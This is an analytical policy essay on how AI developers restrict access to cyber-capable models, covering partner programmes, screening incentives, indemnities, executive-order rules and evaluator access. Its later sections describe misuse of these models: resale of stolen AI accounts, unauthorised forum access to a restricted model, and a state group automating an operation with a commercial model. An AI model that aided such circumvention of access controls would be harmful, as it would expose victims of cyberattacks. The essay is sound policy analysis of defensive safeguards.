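OpenAI started a partner programme in June that lets security companies use its cyber models in the products and services they sell, as ITPro reported. In August it expanded the programme to more companies, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that an approved partner's access to the models doesn't pass to its customers.

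OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the current page for partners, describes two routes that are close to Anthropic's first two types. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and customers receive the results. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into a limited workflow with "curated outputs". CrowdStrike, for example, uses the models in a product that assesses risks in a customer's cloud systems and suggests fixes, while SentinelOne's experts use them to analyse malware and signs of a break-in.

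OpenAI seems to allow more powerful access inside products than Anthropic. Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access, but OpenAI's partners can get Daybreak Blue or Red depending on the work. Cisco is testing both in scanners that look for hidden threats in add-ons for AI agents. The product's own limits matter more with Red because the underlying model refuses very little.

OpenAI also publishes less about what it requires. Its safeguards for partners "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, so an outsider can't tell which of these a particular product has. But OpenAI's engineers help partners build and validate their products before launch, so the company should learn much more about the design than it would from an application form.

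### Delegated screening

Letting a deployer choose users has an advantage, since the deployer usually knows them better. A manager may notice that an employee is behaving oddly, and OpenAI points out that its partners know their customers' systems. But the deployer doesn't bear all the harm if it chooses badly. If a security firm serves a criminal by mistake, most of the loss falls on the criminal's victims.

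Suppose a deployer has 1,000 customers and can divide them into three groups. Each legitimate customer brings a benefit of 1, all of which the deployer earns, and each malicious customer does harm of 10,000. These figures, like those in the examples below, are invented.

| Group | Customers | Expected number malicious | Benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | 900 | 0.009 | 900 | 90 |
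| Newer | 90 | 0.09 | 90 | 900 |
| Unknown | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5,000 |

A developer that can't tell the groups apart has to refuse everybody, because the expected harm of 5,990 exceeds the total benefit of about 1,000. A deployer that bore all the harm would serve only the long-standing customers, for a net benefit of 810, which is what the developer hopes to gain by delegating.

If the deployer bears only 5% of the harm, it counts the expected harm from the newer customers as 45 instead of 900, so it serves them too. The total benefit and expected harm are then both 990, so delegation yields no net benefit. If the deployer bears 0.1%, it serves all three groups, and the result is far worse than refusing everybody. Malicious customers may also pay the deployer, which makes it even less inclined to turn them away.

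The developer therefore has to make the deployer bear more of the harm or give it fewer decisions to make.

### Limits on what the deployer can decide

Anthropic grants access to an organisation, but on its developer platform the access takes effect only when an administrator assigns it to particular workspaces, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. The organisation chooses which individuals get access, and the administrator can add people later without a new application. In the two upper tiers, though, they must belong to the team named in the approved application, and everyone has to meet the tier's security requirements.

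The limits of 75 and 25 seats also give the organisation a reason to choose carefully. If 100 testers could use Red Team Access, giving a seat to someone who hardly needs it means leaving out a colleague who does. An organisation with only 20 testers doesn't have to make this choice, because it has enough seats for all of them.

Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation. Anthropic advises approved organisations to withhold access from employees who don't do security work, but a company on this plan can't do that without removing those employees from the plan. The filters on Defense Access, the lower tier, make this less serious than it would be with Red Team Access.

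Bans on resale keep the chain of delegation short. A deployer may know its own customers well but know nothing about its customers' customers. Anthropic can remove a participant from its programme for serving customers without explicit approval. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, the contract for organisations in its programme, lets a customer give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. The customer may not share its credentials with third parties, or share or sell the capabilities, without OpenAI's "express prior written consent". A partner that puts the models into its products would presumably need that consent.

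The addendum also requires a customer to tell OpenAI about material changes to the information in its application. Giving false information or failing to report a change counts as a material breach. The customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use of its credentials, including use by its own staff for an unapproved purpose.

OpenAI can respond by suspending or ending access without a refund, or by doing anything else it considers necessary for safety and security. An honest firm therefore has the same reason to keep quiet as the testing firm in the earlier example, whose employee strayed onto the wrong network. Its expected loss was 20 if it kept quiet and 50 if it reported the incident.

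### When an indemnity has force

Under the addendum's indemnity, the customer must cover liabilities, damages and costs, including reasonable legal fees, that are payable to a third party and arise from "any use of the Approved Access Credentials in violation of this TAC Addendum". The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, so the amount has no cap. As worded, the clause also covers misuse by a thief, because it refers to "any use" and the customer is responsible for everything that happens under the credentials.

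Several things have to happen before a deployer pays:

- A third party needs a claim that costs OpenAI money. The indemnity protects OpenAI, so it doesn't directly compensate victims, and it may be worth little if the law doesn't hold OpenAI responsible for what its users do. Victims might still sue the deployer themselves.
- Somebody has to trace the harm to the deployer's credentials and show that the use broke the terms. This is difficult if the victim doesn't know that the attacker used a model.
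- The deployer has to have money within reach of a court.

In the example with three groups of customers, suppose each unit is worth $5,000, so a malicious customer does $50 million in damage. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that OpenAI has to pay the whole sum and can claim it from the deployer. A deployer with $100 million expects to lose $10 million per malicious customer, or 20% of the harm, enough to make it refuse the newer customers. A deployer with $1 million can't lose more than that, so it expects to lose $200,000, or 0.4% of the harm. It refuses the unknown customers but still serves the newer ones.

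The small deployer would have to bear about 10% of the harm before it refused the newer customers. Even if tracing were certain, it would bear only 2%. The prospect of losing access adds a little to its incentive. If access is worth another $3 million in future profits, the deployer has $4 million at stake, and with a 20% chance of being caught, its expected loss is 1.6% of the harm. A developer could require small deployers to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to check how deployers choose their customers. OpenAI's addendum doesn't require insurance.

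An indemnity therefore works best on large, honest companies, which also have reputations to protect and may have been careful anyway. Like other kinds of liability, it does little to deter a criminal front company but may scare off a small honest firm, which could go bankrupt because of one stolen account.

The indemnity can, however, make honest firms more willing to report a theft. Suppose keeping quiet about a stolen account lets the thief keep using it, which adds 40 to what the firm expects to pay. Silence now costs 60 and reporting still costs 50, so the firm reports. The indemnity doesn't encourage a firm to report an employee's past mistake that nobody else has noticed, because the damage is already done and reporting only makes the firm more likely to have to pay.

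Government bodies don't have to accept the indemnity if the law forbids it. Instead, OpenAI sets tighter limits on what government users may do. They may use the access only for authorised defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure. They may not use it for general corporate security or commercial product development, and they may not resell it or build it into a product. Contractors may take part, but only for work within the approved scope. A private contractor would presumably have to accept the indemnity, since the exception covers only government entities.

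### Cloud platforms

Many organisations use Claude or GPT through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When they apply for Anthropic's programme, Anthropic still vets them itself. An applicant creates an Anthropic account and links a cloud account to it, which involves running a command that shows the applicant administers the cloud account. The cloud company can then handle the billing and run the model without deciding who qualifies.

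It is harder to see what the customer does. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that, subject to an exception, Anthropic had no access to customers' inputs or outputs through the technology it supplied to Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Under the current programme, customers of Google's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

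Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't yet support. For now, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Anthropic has already decided to trust these organisations without reviewing their content. It plans to open Bedrock to customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards once that system is available.

OpenAI applies its addendum to customers who use its programme through Bedrock, although a different version of its general services agreement governs the rest of the relationship. The bans on sharing, the duty to report and the indemnity therefore apply however the customer connects. They may matter more on a cloud platform, where OpenAI is less likely to notice a breach itself.

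### Keeping access with the approved person

Screening a user achieves little if someone else can use the account. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login for its two upper tiers, and for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. This login uses a physical key or a passkey that works only with the genuine site, so an employee can't be tricked into logging in through a fake one. OpenAI requires individuals to use hardware security keys, which serve the same purpose.

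API keys are a separate weakness because anyone who holds one can use the model without logging in as a person. If one of Anthropic's seven-day keys is stolen at a random point before it expires and nobody notices, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key that lasts a year.

Three and a half days may still be too long, because thieves have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day on some companies' accounts, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). The article reports on investigations by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant. Defense Access bans API keys from December, and the two upper tiers already require administrators to turn them off. Anthropic recommends instead that software prove its identity through the organisation's own login service and get a temporary credential.

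A strong login doesn't help much if someone takes over the computer after the employee logs in, which is one reason for the device rules in the upper tiers. Company devices also make it harder for an approved employee to lend his access to a friend, since he would have to hand over a computer that his employer can inspect. But he can still type in the friend's questions himself.

### Resale and theft so far

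Criminals trade access to AI models on a considerable scale. Underground sellers offer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times interview with Google's threat analyst John Hultquist. Some sellers promise to replace an account for free if the developer blocks it. Techzine reports that the average price of an account doubled in 2026. The increase could mean that demand has grown or that accounts have become harder to steal.

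Most resale of AI access seems to involve ordinary models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes research by the identity company Okta on resale services, including one with 881 users and another with nearly 970. The models they advertised, such as Claude Opus 4.8, were generally available, so buyers got a discount or some anonymity but not access to a restricted model. They also got little privacy, because a service that passes on their prompts can read them.

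A seller of restricted access would need a supply of vetted accounts. Keeping a promise to replace blocked accounts would be expensive if each replacement had to pass a business check or come from an organisation with strong security. A seller who needs only one account and a few wealthy customers could still operate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse case that involved Mythos-class models or Fable was one of illicit distillation, which means using a model's outputs without permission to train another model. The report presents the most notable cases, so it would probably have included a serious attack with Mythos if Anthropic had caught one. But relatively few people had access to Mythos during that period, and the report can't cover misuse that Anthropic didn't detect.

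However, people have used a restricted model without permission. A handful of members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it regularly two weeks later, according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group hadn't used it for cyberattacks and that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

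If the access did come through a supplier, better screening of the companies in Project Glasswing wouldn't have prevented it. The contractor had never applied to the programme and didn't need to steal an account from anyone who had. A developer therefore has to apply the same limits on people, devices and credentials to its suppliers as to its customers.

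## Who sets the admission criteria, and who is left out

When members of an online forum got into Mythos in April 2026, most security professionals couldn't apply for access because Anthropic chose the users itself. Both companies now take applications, but the US government also influences who gets the most powerful models. Honest defenders can therefore lack access without failing any check, because a rule excludes people like them or because they never learn the criteria.

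### Two positions in spring 2026

In April, OpenAI argued for admitting anyone who could pass a check. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN that the company shouldn't be "the sole determinants of who gets access", as Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. She wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence, not only the biggest companies. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI planned to rely on identity checks and monitoring, and to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

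Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. It argued that releasing it gradually would help slow an arms race with hackers.

OpenAI stressed the number of defenders who would benefit, while Anthropic stressed the harm from each wrong admission. They were also discussing different models, so if Anthropic's Mythos Preview was more dangerous than OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, the two companies could have applied the same admission rule and reached different answers.

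Identity checks still involve choosing who gets access, because somebody has to decide which documents count. OpenAI also started more cautiously than its argument suggests. It first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It left out US government agencies until later that month, when it opened the programme to vetted federal, state and local bodies.

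The two positions have since moved closer together. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had Mythos by June, and in October Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals. It also offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it had selected and stopped taking individual applications for Daybreak Red. Both companies now accept a wide range of applicants for defensive work but keep much more discretion over who gets the capabilities that worry them most.

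### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold.

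These duties fall on the agencies. Developers can choose whether to take part in a framework with three steps:

- A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
- If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to anyone else.
- It works with the government to select "trusted partners", who get the model early in order to strengthen critical infrastructure.

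One part of the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Another part tells agencies to help bring cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the definition of a covered model is narrow.

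The government can also order companies to restrict access. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration with the suspension across the cyber and technology sectors.

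Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and institutions, but it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). When the ban ended, Fable 5 became widely available again, while Mythos 5 returned only to US-based organisations with federal approval, according to Newsday. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework has to consider that the government may use compulsory powers if it refuses.

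The US government also takes part in Anthropic's own programme, reviewing every application for Specialized Access in depth with the company. Anthropic sets no target for how long these reviews take, and doesn't explain in its guidance what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. It is also unclear whether the reviews are connected to the trusted partners in the order.

### The case for secrecy, and against it

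The White House presented the framework to leading developers on 4 August and doesn't plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself isn't. The Next Web reported that an official told reporters this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. The list of trusted partners is also unpublished, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

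Some of this secrecy has a good security reason. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that if the government published its benchmark, adversaries could work out which exploits it can and can't detect. A public list of trusted partners might also show thieves whom to attack.

Publishing admission criteria also helps impostors prepare. Suppose that 80% of legitimate applicants and 8% of malicious ones pass under secret criteria, and that publication raises these shares to 95% and 19% (these figures are invented). A larger share of legitimate applicants gets in, but passing now multiplies the odds that an applicant is legitimate by 5 instead of 10. Secrecy could therefore be worthwhile for the most dangerous capabilities. But the programme can avoid much of this loss in accuracy by publishing what applicants must prove and keeping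 secret how reviewers look for forgeries.

Under export controls, the US government has long published limits, such as bit lengths for encryption, so that companies can determine their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). By contrast, De Mooy found that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models in August 2026 with no published criteria for eligibility.

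In a related proposal, *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends that the US standards institute NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after a period for public comment. Without published criteria, the government may favour firms it already knows, and smaller operators of critical infrastructure may lose out. The precedent is a federal cyber defence partnership that started in 2021 with mostly large cloud and security companies and never published clear criteria for joining. Advisers to the agency running it later asked the agency to clarify them.

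Developers also have little chance to dispute a decision about a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) observes that the record is classified and that the order defines no standard for designating models. The NSA helps set the threshold and also decides which models meet it. De Mooy proposes giving developers a written explanation, with narrow redactions, and an appeal to another authority. She also proposes that the government release a model by default when the review period ends, unless it can name a legal power to restrict it further.

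Other countries have even less influence. The June directive showed allied governments and companies that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to a model overnight. RUSI expects this to increase efforts to develop models elsewhere, and cites a group of British companies planning a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". It contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets the EU's AI Office demand access to models, but under published legal powers. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. Until that happens, a foreign power grid operator may have to persuade both an American company and the American government that it is trustworthy.

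### Legitimate applicants who don't fit

Independent researchers are the clearest case of exclusion by category, since neither company now accepts their applications for its more offensive tiers. This rule probably screens by legal form more than by risk. A researcher who can't apply for Red Team Access under his own name could found a company, which would meet Anthropic's evidence requirement for testing firms if it had a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. If Anthropic approved the company, which isn't guaranteed, the same person would be doing the work. Anthropic may gain a company it can hold responsible, but a new company with one employee and few assets offers little protection.

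Small testing firms have more options, but those without such a credit or a recognised accreditation need at least two certified testers. One excellent tester is not enough, even if clients praise the firm. The firm also needs an Enterprise or developer account, because the cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access.

Open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, which covers most of what they need to fix their own software. They have to pay for a plan, and those on the cheapest one also have to buy usage credits to use Mythos models. They must show photo identification, so maintainers who work under pseudonyms have to give Anthropic their legal names. Those who fear their own governments may reasonably decline.

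Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, which puts applicants from countries without a searchable registry at a disadvantage. The DNA-screening study by Acelas and colleagues found reputable Chinese researchers who used personal email addresses, so a programme that treats such addresses as suspicious will flag some honest people more often than others.

An overall refusal rate can hide how much more often a programme refuses legitimate applicants whose records are hard to find. Suppose 1,000 well-documented legitimate applicants each have a 95% chance of passing, and 200 other legitimate applicants have a 60% chance because their records are harder to find. The programme wrongly refuses 130 of the 1,200, or about 11%. The poorly documented applicants make up a sixth of the total but account for 80 of the 130 refusals. The programme could accept weaker documents from applicants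 in countries where records are hard to find, but an impostor would then claim to come from one of those countries. A video interview or a reference from an organisation that the developer already knows would be safer, though it takes more staff time.

Some applicants can't qualify by providing better evidence. In October, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A hospital may operate under a government that could seize its account. Refusing it may be the right decision under the admission rule, even though the hospital has done nothing wrong and can't change its government.

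### Missing figures on refusals and appeals

Neither company seems to publish how many people apply to its cyber programme, how many it refuses or how many challenge a refusal. Most of the available figures are targets. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It has since set separate targets for its two lower tiers, and a target of about a week for reviewing a service that a firm wants to offer its customers. Red Team reviews are taking longer than their target, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

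Rejected applicants can reapply, but Anthropic's guidance mentions no separate appeal. They can add evidence when they reapply, but they may not get a different reviewer or an explanation, and any misunderstanding of the original evidence may be repeated.

Anthropic probably already has data that would help estimate wrongful refusals. In the earlier example of repeated applications, 949 legitimate applicants and about 2 malicious ones passed on their second try, so nearly everyone admitted that way had been wrongly refused the first time. A programme could publish how many of its successful applicants had been refused before, how long they waited and which countries they came from, without revealing how it detects forgeries. These figures would still omit honest people who gave up after one refusal and those who never applied because they expected to fail.

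The government hasn't published figures on its approvals either. De Mooy proposes annual unclassified statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

### Independent safety evaluators

A customer's access may not be enough for an evaluator, who tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. For example, someone testing whether a model will assist with extortion has to send requests that Anthropic prohibits in all its tiers. An evaluator may also need to test the model without its filters, examine its internal calculations, or retrain it to see whether it has hidden abilities.

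*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much access evaluators have to a model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. It combines access and information into three levels, meant to specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice asks for but doesn't define.

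| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and see the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they can examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

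The time evaluators get with a model can matter as much as their level of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more than 20 working days, an evaluator can design tests for the particular model, fix mistakes and run the tests again.

Deeper access is risky even if the evaluator is honest. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and a dishonest evaluator could use an unfiltered version to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, audit trails, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that let evaluators run internal tests without receiving the model itself. This is plausible for a few well-known organisations. If hundreds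 of evaluators wanted AL3 access, the developer would again have to decide whom to admit, with a much larger *H*.

The developer also has a conflict of interest in screening evaluators that it doesn't have in screening ordinary customers. Both the developer and the public want to exclude dangerous customers, but the developer may also prefer evaluators who are unlikely to find anything embarrassing. Many evaluators are small and risk depending financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. An evaluator who needs access to the developer's next model also has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

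Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A thorough evaluator would find it 80% of the time and a superficial one 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the thorough evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 8%. If the superficial one finds nothing, it falls only to 26%. Outsiders who know that the developer chose the evaluator, but not how thorough the evaluator is, can't tell which figure applies.

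The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Defense Department assign federally funded research centres to test models under the executive order. The government funds these centres and they can accept only limited outside work, so developers have no control over their income. The proposal would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Developers would no longer choose their examiner, but the NSA would still make the final decision. The centres would report to the same agencies that run the framework, and because the report would be classified, the public might learn no more than it does now.

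Researchers could also test models without anyone selecting them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that developers' terms of service effectively threaten bans or lawsuits against people who look for safety flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter that March asking for protection. Klyman and colleagues proposed that Congress create a legal safe harbour for good-faith research on AI platforms, and extend the Defense Department's rewards for reporting security flaws to cover unsafe model behaviour.

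The safe harbour's proponents answer the objection that more testing is dangerous by saying that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Their claim that safety testing adds no risk seems too strong for the capabilities discussed here, since a successful test may produce a working exploit. Their better argument is that the safe harbour would protect only research conducted under strict rules. Such rules could require researchers to report findings privately and destroy dangerous outputs, and compliance is easier to verify than a researcher's intentions. But a safe harbour protects researchers from punishment without lifting any filter, so those who need AL2 or AL3 access would still depend on the developer.

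### When anyone can download a similar model

Once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is as capable as a restricted one, a malicious user can use the open one without passing a check. The harm added by a wrong admission, *H*, then falls towards zero, leaving little reason to burden honest applicants. The government's framework appears to leave out open-weight models altogether, although Nolan notes that Chinese open-weight models are among the releases that worry Washington most.

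How soon this happens depends on the lag between restricted and open-weight models. According to RUSI's June 2026 analysis, open models are commonly estimated to be some months behind, but the data for this estimate is disputed. RUSI also reports that some open releases are close to the leading models on cyber benchmarks, while closed models are still better at the deepest reasoning about how to exploit flaws. The lag may therefore be short for routine tasks and longer for those that Red Team Access and Daybreak Red exist to control.

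Skilled attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight release either. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model with its own software around it. In such cases, screening for the restricted tiers prevents less harm than one would expect from the benchmark scores.

The main reply is that even a short lead gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them easily. If defenders patch 20% of the remaining flaws each month, a three-month lead leaves 51% of them unpatched, and a six-month lead leaves 26%. This substantial benefit recurs with each new model that is ahead of the open ones.

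Patching may be much slower than that. By October, Glasswing members had reported patches for about 7% of the flaws found since April. If that were the true rate, 93% would still be unpatched after six months and 86% after a year. The real rate is presumably higher, but a longer lag helps little if nobody uses it to install patches. Hospitals and volunteers who get access late, or not at all, also lose part of the lead.

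A developer should therefore review its tiers whenever a capable open-weight model appears, and drop the checks for whatever that model can already do. It would need to compare the models task by task, because an open model that matches Mythos at finding flaws may still be worse at turning them into attacks. Keeping the old checks would mainly push honest applicants towards the open models. RUSI expects American restrictions to push whole countries the same way, and points to Singapore, whose national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's open Qwen models.
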